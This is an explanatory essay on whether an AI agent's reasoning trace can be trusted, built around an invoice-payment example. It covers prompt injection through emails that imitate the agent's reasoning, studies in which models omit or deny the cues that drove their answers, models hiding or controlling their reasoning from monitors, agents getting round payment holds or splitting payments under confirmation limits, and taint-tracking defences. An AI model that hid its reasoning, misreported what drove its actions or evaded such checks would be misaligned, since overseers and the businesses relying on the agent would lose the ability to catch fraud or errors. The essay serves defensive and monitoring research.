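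In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to trust each channel through which it receives information only as far as the channel's security warrants, and never to assume that a channel is completely secure. A channel's security depends on who can write to it, how easily someone could corrupt it, and whether Claude can inspect it. A channel that only Claude can write to is typically more secure than one that users or operators can write to. Claude's own reasoning would therefore normally warrant fairly high trust, but not full trust.

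OpenAI's ranking is about authority, which a model's own text lacks no matter how reliable it is. Anthropic's advice on channels concerns reliability, so it is closer to a judgement about evidence.

Role confusion causes trouble for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches. Under Anthropic's, a model that mistakes an email for its own reasoning assigns it to the wrong channel and trusts it too much. Under OpenAI's ranking, the mistake should be harmless because tool output and assistant text are both in the bottom tier. Yet the attacks by Ye and colleagues worked on OpenAI's models. A model follows its own reasoning because it has learned to continue from what it has already worked out, not because the reasoning has a high rank.

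### Why a model can't simply discount its own reasoning

Suppose the supplier's invoice lists $480 of goods and a $60 credit for a returned item. The agent writes that the total due is $420, and a few lines later it fills in the correct payment amount because it can read the subtraction it has already done. If it treated "$420" as a claim from a stranger, it would have to redo the subtraction. The second result would be just as suspect as the first, because the model would have written that too.

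Models write out their reasoning because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Ye and colleagues describe what would happen if developers trained a model to distrust reasoning-like text without first teaching it to tell roles apart. The model would have to doubt its real reasoning as well as imitations. Attackers could keep rewording their imitations until one didn't look suspicious, while the model used part of its capacity to check reasoning that was nearly always its own. The model would also no longer consistently act on what it had written, so the trace would be a poorer guide to its behaviour. This could reduce faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what produced the model's action.

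They see the same problem with user requests. An agent trained to resist anything that looks like a dangerous file upload will sometimes refuse when an employee asks it to upload a file. What is allowed then depends on the model's judgement rather than on the person with authority.

A model can still be selective, checking who approved the new account without doubting its arithmetic. It can check whether the payment is approved against the employee's request or the supplier's record, which are both outside the trace, so the check needn't be circular. Training models to return to the source for claims about permission seems worthwhile, and Opus 4.7's concessions suggest that it can work. But this helps only if the model does the check and reads the source correctly. Ou's models were given the true request and still misreported it.

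If the surrounding system checks the model's conclusions before acting on them, the model can go on using its reasoning as before. The agent subtracts $60 from $480, relies on the result and proposes a payment of $420. If it has also accepted a false claim about the account, the payment tool will catch the error when it checks the supplier's record, whether the claim came from an email, an edited trace or the model itself. This limits the effects of the model's conclusions without making the model distrust its own reasoning, which would change how it thinks and could make it worse at its job.

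The two proposals are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. That a model can't work if it distrusts its own reasoning is a good objection to the first proposal, but it doesn't apply to the second. But the system can protect only what it checks. If the employee asks the agent which supplier offers the best terms, and text on a supplier's website that imitates the agent's reasoning sways the answer, there may be no tool call to block. Only a model that keeps better track of its sources would help there, so there is reason to keep improving models even where the system around them is sound.

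Ye and colleagues suggest that software could use their probes to compare each passage's official role with the role the probe detects, and raise an alarm if the model represents text inside tool tags as its own reasoning. This could flag an attack before the model writes anything. It would work only for someone with access to the model's activations, which for closed models means the provider.

### Stored and signed reasoning

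An agent's reasoning often outlasts the step that produced it. Many applications store the conversation themselves and send it back to the provider with each new call. The agent may also save a conclusion to memory, or the application may shorten a long conversation to make room. OpenAI says ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts when this happens, and users may not know what was dropped. In such an agent, the sentence "the new account is approved" could remain after the email it was based on has been removed, and the model would have no source to check it against.

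Someone might change the reasoning while it is in storage, and the results from Napa and colleagues suggest that the model may well fail to detect the change. A cryptographic signature is a more dependable safeguard. When the model finishes a block of reasoning, the provider uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text and attaches it to the block. The provider checks the code when the block comes back. If even one character has changed, the code no longer matches, and nobody without the key can make a new one that does. Anthropic uses such signatures on the reasoning that Claude returns to developers. OpenAI can return reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer's application can store and send back but can't read. Encryption by itself only hides the text, but modern forms usually also reveal any alteration.

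A valid signature shows that the reasoning came from the provider's model and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, or that the model was free of outside influence when it wrote it. In the invoice case, the signature would help against some problems and not others:

| Problem | What the signature does |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the stored trace to say that the account is approved | The check fails, and the provider can reject the trace |
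| The model believes the dishonest email and writes "approved" | The check passes |
| The model reads the wrong row of the supplier list | The check passes |
| An intruder alters the model's activations, as in Ou's experiment | The check passes |
| The email imitates the model's reasoning | There is nothing to check, because the email arrives as tool output |
| Someone submits genuine reasoning from a different task | The check fails only if the signature also covers the surrounding conversation |

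The most likely attack on the invoice agent is the dishonest email, and a signature doesn't help against it. When the model repeats the attacker's claim in its reasoning, the signature correctly shows that the model wrote those words and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether the model was mistaken or deceived.

"Integrity" can mislead here because it has two meanings. In cryptography it means that data hasn't changed, whereas an integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data. A signed trace can therefore be unchanged and still deserve a low integrity label. A developer who assumes a trace is safe to act on because its signature is valid is trusting it more than the signature justifies.

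Signing is still worthwhile because it removes a class of tampering and lets an investigator rely on the trace as a record of what the model wrote. That is very useful when a monitor uses the trace as evidence, even though the record may contain mistakes.

### Reasoning from other agents

In a larger company, one agent might read the invoices and another might make the payments. The second agent receives the first agent's conclusions, perhaps with some of its reasoning. It can judge that reasoning no better than the first agent could, and it may never see the original email.

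The role that the orchestrator gives the message also matters. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* describes the user role as input from end users, but also as a catch-all for other data that a developer wants to give the model. If the orchestrator passes on the first agent's summary as a user message, the words "pay the new account" move from the bottom tier to one whose instructions the model should normally follow, even though nobody with authority has approved them. Sending the summary as tool output, or marking it as quoted text, formally keeps it in the bottom tier, but role confusion means that the receiving model may ignore the difference. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new version also tells the model not to bypass a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which covers the agent that sends the work on but not the one that receives it.

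One agent could also influence another without giving it instructions. Suppose a payment agent finds that invoices clear faster if it splits them into amounts too small to need confirmation. A second agent that reads its log may start doing the same. The log would pass a signature check, because the text came from the first agent and not from an outsider.

A rule that gives other agents' text no authority might not prevent this either, because the first agent can influence the next by example, without issuing a command. A payment tool can refuse the split invoice, but it must also refuse any attempt by the next agent.

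## Does the written reasoning show what drove the action?

A signature can confirm that a model wrote a particular trace. But an investigator looking into a wrong payment will mostly want to know why the agent made it, and even a genuine trace may not explain that.

### Four properties of a trace

A trace is genuine if the model wrote it and nobody has changed it since. It is correct if its statements are true, faithful if it reports what in fact produced the action, and informative if a monitor can learn from it what the agent has done or is about to do. People often run these together when they call a trace reliable, but the invoice agent could write traces that have one property and lack another:

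| What happens | The trace is | The trace is not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the wrong row of the supplier list and writes "this account is on file" | Genuine and faithful | Correct |
| The agent pays three weeks early because an email said the finance director hates late payments, but writes only that the invoice matches the order | Genuine and correct | Faithful |
| The agent gets round a hold and writes "supplier on hold, other account approved" | Informative, because it shows that the agent had read about the hold | Correct, because nobody approved the account |
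| The agent records its real reason in a shorthand that no monitor can read | Genuine and faithful | Informative |
| Someone replaces the trace with another model's accurate notes on the invoice | Correct | Genuine |

Developers can check a trace's signature to confirm that it is genuine and the supplier's record to confirm that the account number is right. They can measure how informative traces are by giving a monitor cases where they already know what happened. Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody can yet read a model's computation well enough to compare it with the text, a problem Anthropic ran into with Mythos 5. Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness indirectly, by planting a cause for the model's action and seeing whether the model reports it.

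### The hint experiment

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say C.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
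3. If the model now answers A, the researcher keeps the case. Only the hint has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. The researcher reads the trace in each of these cases and counts how often it mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

mention rate = switches to the hinted answer where the trace mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 traces. Its mention rate is 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded because the model either ignored the hint or would have given that answer anyway. A model's answers also vary a little between attempts, so a few of the 200 switches will be due to chance, which makes the score slightly too low. The hint can be an opinion, but researchers have also hidden it in the prompt's metadata, put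 a visual mark beside one option, or supplied worked examples in which the answer is always the same letter.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, but the study established that a long, sensible-looking trace can leave out what decided the answer.

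Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extended this by asking models to reflect on anything unusual in the prompt. The models' answers showed that they had relied on the hints, but they denied it even when the instructions allowed them to use hints. A denial is worse for an investigator than an omission. If the invoice agent doesn't mention an email, someone may still think to ask about it, but if the agent says the email played no part, the inquiry might end there.

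### Cues that arrive through tools

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an office agent gets much of its information by searching inboxes and opening files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

In one scenario from Gema and colleagues, the model has to take a position on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and its context contains evidence of the user's political views. The researchers put this evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They used identical wording in both places, so the two versions differed only in the position of the text and the presence of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model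 had to infer them. The researchers built 5,000 such cases, covering politics, ethics and expertise, and 100 controls without a cue.

Their measure is stricter than a mention. A model can write "the user seems conservative" and then argue the conservative side throughout without ever recording that it chose to do so. Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer. They combined this with how often answers followed the cue at all:

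unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 60% of the traces for those answers record the decision to follow it, then one answer in five (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follows the cue with no record of that decision in its trace.

Gema and colleagues tested this on 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. All of them recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded influence was also higher for tool results in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 points. This range is smaller partly because models like OLMo seldom followed the tool's cue, so there was little influence to leave out. All 15 models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the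 preference from raw material.

Instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap in unrecorded influence between tool results and user messages. A system prompt telling the models to attribute each piece of relevant information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence from the user's message went up, which isn't an improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning moved the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

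The invoice agent receives the employee's request as a user message, but the email about the new bank arrives as a tool result, as does almost anything an attacker could plant. If the finding carries over to this kind of work, traces will be least complete about the inputs a company has most reason to suspect. An investigator who finds no mention of the email in the trace therefore shouldn't conclude that it had no effect. The orchestrator's list of what the agent read before it paid is a better place to start.

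It is uncertain whether the finding carries over. The cues were preferences, whereas an agent has to copy an account number from somewhere. Each test also consisted of one tool call, which the researchers had filled in beforehand, and one answer. Gema and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. Training may have given models different habits for the two kinds of input, or models may describe tool results in words that the automated judges miss. The pattern also held with a second judge from another developer, although the absolute rates differed.

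Some evidence, however, shows that agents can report what they find through tools, perhaps more readily when they have to work out how to use it. Gema and colleagues cite a test by Thaman (2026) in which agents could get a good score by exploiting a shortcut they learned about from files on the system. In 72% of the episodes where an agent took the shortcut, its trace contained an explicit rationale for doing so.

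### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiment wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of values, so a trace that puts it into a sequence of sentences has to leave something out. They applied other measures of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, and many were faithful by those measures, including more than half for some models. Giving models more compute when they answered also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

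This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it should reassure an overseer only a little. An employee explaining a payment can leave out nearly everything they know about the supplier without causing a problem. If they leave out that the account number came from an unexpected email, the explanation lacks the fact that matters most. An omission is harmless when the missing cause wouldn't have changed the overseer's decision, and an overseer can't tell harmless omissions from serious ones by looking at a mention rate.

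Other research tests whether the answer depends on the trace, for example by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important each written step looks with how much it affects the answer. In 100 examples, the researchers compared traces written with and without a planted cue. The number of steps was about the same, but far fewer of them affected the answer when the cue was present. This was true even in the 37 examples where the model gave the cued answer both with and without the cue. In the five examples where the model resisted the cue, its traces looked the same with and without it, but five examples are too few to support a conclusion.

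The invoice agent might similarly list the amount, the due date and the order number, as it would for any invoice, after the email has determined which account it will pay. A reader could not tell from the text that these checks no longer affected the decision.

The design of current models limits how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of computation in sequence before it produces the next token. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must therefore pass through the written reasoning. They add that people might not be able to understand it, since a model could in principle use words with private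 meanings, although training on human writing pushes it towards ordinary language.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, suggests thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning than as the model's account of itself. On that view, the hint experiment tests traces where they are least informative. A model needs no scratchpad to go along with a professor's opinion, and Gema and colleagues accept that it may not need one to tailor an answer either. It is more likely to need one to work out a series of payments that each stay under a confirmation limit and still add up to the right total.

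The argument from serial reasoning could fail if models learned to choose what they write on the scratchpad or became able to do more without it, and developers now measure both abilities.

### Control over what a trace contains

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports how well the model could control its reasoning when asked. The test has more than 13,000 tasks. Each takes a problem from an established set, such as graduate-level science questions or software repairs, and adds one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain relevant keywords, write only in lowercase, or add a given word to every sentence. With an invoice, for example, it might have to work out the payment without using the word "bank" in its reasoning.

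OpenAI considers a low score good news, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. When the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction in 0.3% of cases, and its predecessor GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 0.2%.

However, short traces are easier to control, and the invoice agent's reasoning might be only a few sentences long, so the company can learn little about its own agent from the 0.3% figure. The test also measures whether a model can control its reasoning when a user asks it to. A model might be able to hide its reasoning but never do so, or it might leave things out through habits that testing with instructions would not reveal, as in the hint experiments.

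Later results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning trace better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign of steganography (hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text) and infers that any concealment may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks, so a model's conduct can apparently improve while becoming harder for its developer to monitor.

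The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar change when it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving the content out, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do anything like this without being told to.

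### Reasoning without written steps

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to control its trace. AISI tested this ability with mathematics problems that models had to answer without any written working, and estimated each problem's difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, the hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. In AISI's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

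*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post published online in September, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs, before the model's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. It uses 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and science. The post's best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes.

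The range is wide because much of the test was too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave a figure of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets with no variation in performance gave about 9 minutes instead. Astra's ability also varied widely between tasks. Without written steps, it followed a chain of ten lookups perfectly but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles. The exact number therefore deserves little weight, but the improvement is hard to dispute. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

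In another experiment, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the prompt included 500 numbers counting upwards. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the model must be using the extra positions for computation that no reader could follow from the text.

The newer results matter little for the invoice agent's simplest inferences. Noticing that one account is on hold and another isn't takes a person a few seconds, and older models could have done it without writing anything down, so a trace was never certain to contain such a thought. The results matter more for elaborate misconduct, such as inventing a supplier and getting it approved over ten tool calls, though readers of the estimate disagreed about how much. One argued that even four minutes of human thinking is plenty to work out which actions would look harmless, and that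 an agent on a long task could repeat this as often as it liked. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour isn't enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

### What is moving the trend

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes in how developers build models. It tracks the two abilities just described, solving problems without a reasoning trace and controlling what the trace contains, as proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

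The ability to do without a trace grew as the underlying model got better at predicting text. Researchers measure this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect on unwritten reasoning. Control over the trace, however, could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

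draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence for the link with perplexity and asked every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. A correlation of this kind doesn't prove much about mechanism, since nearly everything improves as models get better. It does suggest that developers can't easily avoid the problem, because they would have to give up some of what makes a model good.

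Developers have more choice over architecture. The post mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers several times. Looping allows more sequential steps before the model has to write anything, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must appear in the trace. A company that relies on traces would have good reason to ask its supplier whether the model is looped.

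Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its own output. They use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(trace; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | trace)

Here *H* stands for uncertainty. If reading the trace tells you nothing about what the model will do, the two terms are equal and the result is zero. The training uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately made less useful, and monitoring improved in each case. It also helped with models that had not been altered in this way. According to the paper, monitors became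 better at predicting safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, and more of the reasoning affected the answer.

These results show that the decline isn't inevitable, but not that such training can keep up with models like Astra. The training also rewards a trace for predicting the output, which it can do without explaining it. If the invoice agent writes "I will pay the new account" and then pays it, the trace predicts the payment perfectly but omits the email. A monitor could stop that payment, but an investigator wouldn't learn from the trace that the idea came from the email.

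### From "sometimes unfaithful" to "no better than a web page"

On questions of authority, a trace deserves no more weight than any text from outside, and this would be true even if every trace were perfectly faithful.

The conclusion doesn't follow when the trace is used as evidence. A trace comes from the process that the overseer is trying to judge. The model generated it on the way to the action and usually read it before acting. The author of a web page, by contrast, knows nothing about what this agent did on this occasion. A page with planted instructions shows what might have influenced the agent, but not whether it did.

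Some invented numbers show how an unreliable trace can still be useful. Suppose the agent gets round a hold in 1 of every 1,000 payments. When it does, it writes something telling, such as "the other account has no hold", 30% of the time. In ordinary payments a remark like that turns up 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the remark = odds before × (30% ÷ 1%)

The remark multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability of an evaded hold from 0.1% to about 3%. That is a good reason for someone to look at the payment, though far from proof. If there is no such remark, the odds change by a factor of 70% ÷ 99%, or about 0.7, and the probability falls only to about 0.07%. So a trace can still be worth reading even if it omits the truth in most bad cases, but the absence of a remark is only weak evidence that the agent didn't evade a hold. The same words on an unrelated web page would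 leave the odds unchanged, because they would be there whether or not the agent was evading a hold.

As traces become less revealing, the first of these figures falls. If better control or more unwritten reasoning cut the 30% to 3%, the remark would only triple the odds, and the company would gain little for the effort of reading. The figure needs to be measured for each model and task, and it may be quite different for a ten-step fraud than for a single payment. A trace can also be worse than a web page if its reader believes its reassurances, as the monitor did when Mythos 5 talked of a simulation.

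All of this concerns what the agent did and why. Outside text may well be better evidence of whether the new account really belongs to the supplier. A bank's confirmation or the supplier's signed contract could settle that, whereas the agent's only information about the account is what it has read.

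## How does taint tracking label what a model writes?

Taint-tracking software labels each piece of data by its source, follows the data through the system, and puts the same label on whatever the data influences. Information-flow control adds rules about which labelled data may reach which actions or readers. Neither technique checks whether the data is true. Both are much older than AI agents. TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, used taint tracking to detect apps sending out private data.

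### Labels in an ordinary program

A tracker needs a list of sources, where untrusted data comes in, and a list of sinks, the operations such data must not control. For the invoice agent, incoming email is a source and the payment tool is a sink. Suppose an ordinary program with no model in it handled the invoices, and contained these two lines:

1. Set *account* to the account number in the email.
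2. If the email mentions an early-payment discount, set *pay_today* to "yes".

Line 1 copies the sender's data, while line 2 assigns the word "yes", which the programmer wrote. But the sender's email still determines, through the branch, whether *pay_today* becomes "yes", and a tracker that followed only copying would miss that influence.

The tracker also needs a way to combine labels when a value has several sources. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranged labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join, written ⊔. The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with U as the more restrictive:

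T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality labels that list permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists, as in the earlier example of the sales figures. A system can track both trust and confidentiality by giving each value two labels.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give a propagation rule that covers both copying and branches. Slightly simplified, it is

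ℓ(result) = pc ⊔ ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ)

Here ℓ means "the label of", and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the values a step uses. The program-counter label, pc, records what has influenced the decision to run the step at all. In words, a result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing that went into it or caused the program to compute it. When the program enters a branch, the tracker updates pc for the steps inside:

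pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(condition)

The condition in line 2 comes from the email, so pc′ is U. The word "yes" is T, but U ⊔ T = U, so *pay_today* is untrusted. If the payment tool accepts only T, the system will refuse a payment that depends on either line.

### Labels in a model's context

A model has no lines of code for a tracker to follow. Any token in the context may affect any token the model writes afterwards, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating those influences as an open research problem. The safe rule is to assume that everything the model has read has influenced everything it writes:

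ℓ(output) = ℓ(*m*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*m*ₖ)

where *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are all the messages in the context. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this rule in Fides, a research system from Microsoft. It covers copying and branching together. The model may copy the account number from the email, or the email may merely persuade it to pay sooner, and the output is U either way.

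The code around the model still needs its own program-counter label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for programs that call models, finds that without this label the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. An agent is such a case because the model's reply can determine what runs next.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that models are bad at keeping part of their context out of their writing, which supports the safe rule even though a model presumably ignores much of what it reads. The researchers gave each model a secret word and told it to write a story without revealing the word. All seven models in the main comparison leaked information about it. When the researchers told them to avoid any related themes or imagery, most models' scores fell below chance, which is also a leak because a reader can learn from what a writer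 conspicuously avoids. The study concerned secrets, not attacks, but it shows that text can influence a model's output even when none of its words appear there.

Under the safe rule, the original invoice run looks like this:

| Event | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the employee's request arrive | T | T |
| The model reasons that it should search the inbox | T | T |
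| The tool returns the email | U | U |
| The model reasons that the new account is approved | U | U |
| The model proposes the payment | U | The system blocks the call |

Taint tracking labels the reasoning the model wrote before the email arrived as trusted and the reasoning it wrote afterwards as untrusted. The untrusted reasoning includes some sound statements, such as that the employee wants this invoice paid. The label depends only on what the model had read when it wrote them.

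In a system like this, a developer can't enforce a blanket rule that reasoning is always untrusted by labelling all reasoning U from the first word. The agent's tool calls follow from its reasoning, so every call would also be U, and the payment tool would refuse them all, even when the agent had read only the employee's request. The rule needs a check that works whatever the label is, such as comparing the payment with the supplier's record.

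### Paying the invoice with labels

Blocking the payment protects the company, but the supplier still hasn't received its $420. The agent can do little to get the supplier paid once it has read the email, so Fides is designed to keep the agent from reading the email.

When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data, or have an isolated model read the data and answer a question about it. The isolated model has no tools, and Fides can force its answer into a fixed format, such as yes or no. Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. Fides changes it by hiding only the data that would otherwise taint the context.

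With these parts, a company could arrange the invoice run as follows:

1. The main model searches the inbox. The email's text is U, so the system stores it in a variable, and the context stays T.
2. The main model looks up the supplier that the employee named. The company's own supplier list returns the account on file, which is T.
3. The main model asks the isolated model for the total due, as a whole number of cents from 0 to 50,000. The isolated model reads the email and returns 42000.
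4. The main model proposes a payment of that amount to the account on file. The payment tool's policy requires a T label for the decision to pay and for the account, but accepts a number within these limits as the amount.

The payment goes to the old account. The attacker's account number stays in the variable, and the main model's reasoning is T throughout because the model never saw the email. Any reasoning by the isolated model is U, and the system can discard it. If the supplier has in fact changed banks, someone will have to update the supplier list another way.

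The number is still untrusted in the sense that the email's sender can influence it. Fides handles such cases by adding the format of an answer to its label and ranking formats by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. The amount in step 3 has 50,001 possible values, so it carries at most

log₂(50,001) ≈ 15.6 bits

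That is far too little space for a set of instructions, but enough for a false amount. The sender could bill $499.99 for goods worth $420 or bill for goods that never arrived, and the isolated model could misread a correct invoice. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order would catch most of these problems. Without that check, the company accepts the risk of losing up to $500 per payment and should limit how many payments the agent can make.

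### What Fides achieved

Fides checks two main policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its arguments come from a trusted context. A developer can relax this for particular arguments. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. This policy alone wouldn't stop an injection, but it limits what an injected agent can leak.

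Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each attack hid instructions in data the agent would read. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding data in variables didn't stop every attack because the main model could still choose to open a variable and continue. With the checks switched on, no attack succeeded against either design.

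The result of zero depends on correct labels, which this test more or less guaranteed because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of where attacks will come from. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking:

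| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Fides recovered some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. Fides did better with OpenAI's o1, a better model, completing 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks.

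About 44% of the banking tasks were what the researchers call data-dependent, meaning that the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Many of these tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Fides deliberately blocked most of those, because an attacker could use such a file to redirect a payment. The researchers left fixed-format answers out of the version they tested, so these figures don't show how well the arrangement in step 3 would work.

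Fides also doesn't fully track what an agent's choice of tool calls reveals, though it does follow data into the arguments of those calls. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer something about a confidential file that affected the choice. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding the agent from taking almost any visible action after it reads something secret.

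### Planning before reading

The main model in Fides plans as it goes, whereas CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes the model finish the plan before the system opens any email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how one model reads the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, whenever it needs a value from some text. Instructions injected into an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and small policy functions check that record at every tool call.

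In CaMeL, the planning model does all its reasoning before the agent reads any untrusted text, so none of that reasoning is tainted. But this also means the agent can't revise its plan based on what it finds.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, also plans first, then applies the propagation rule to the whole plan, including branches and loops, before running any of it. If any step would break a policy, nothing runs. The planner gets no second attempt, so it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

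SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent stores between requests. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. SPA shows Tuesday's planner only a description of the stored data, such as "invoice details from Acme". When the plan retrieves the account number itself, the number still has Monday's U label, so the check rejects the payment. A label like this might have helped against the attack on ChatGPT's memory, which no longer depended on the original document.

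Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. With label checks, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, 0.2% of attacks counted as successes, and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. SPA had already rejected the plan in at least two of those successes.

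Labels could add little protection on the original benchmark, because SPA let through only 0.4% of the attacks without them, four in all. Most attacks in that benchmark plant instructions, which a fixed plan ignores. But a fixed plan doesn't protect against false data, such as an emailed invoice that says "We have changed banks" and gives a thief's account number. If the plan is to take the account number from the invoice and pay it, a planner that never reads the email will still send the money to the thief, and only a check on the account number will stop the payment.

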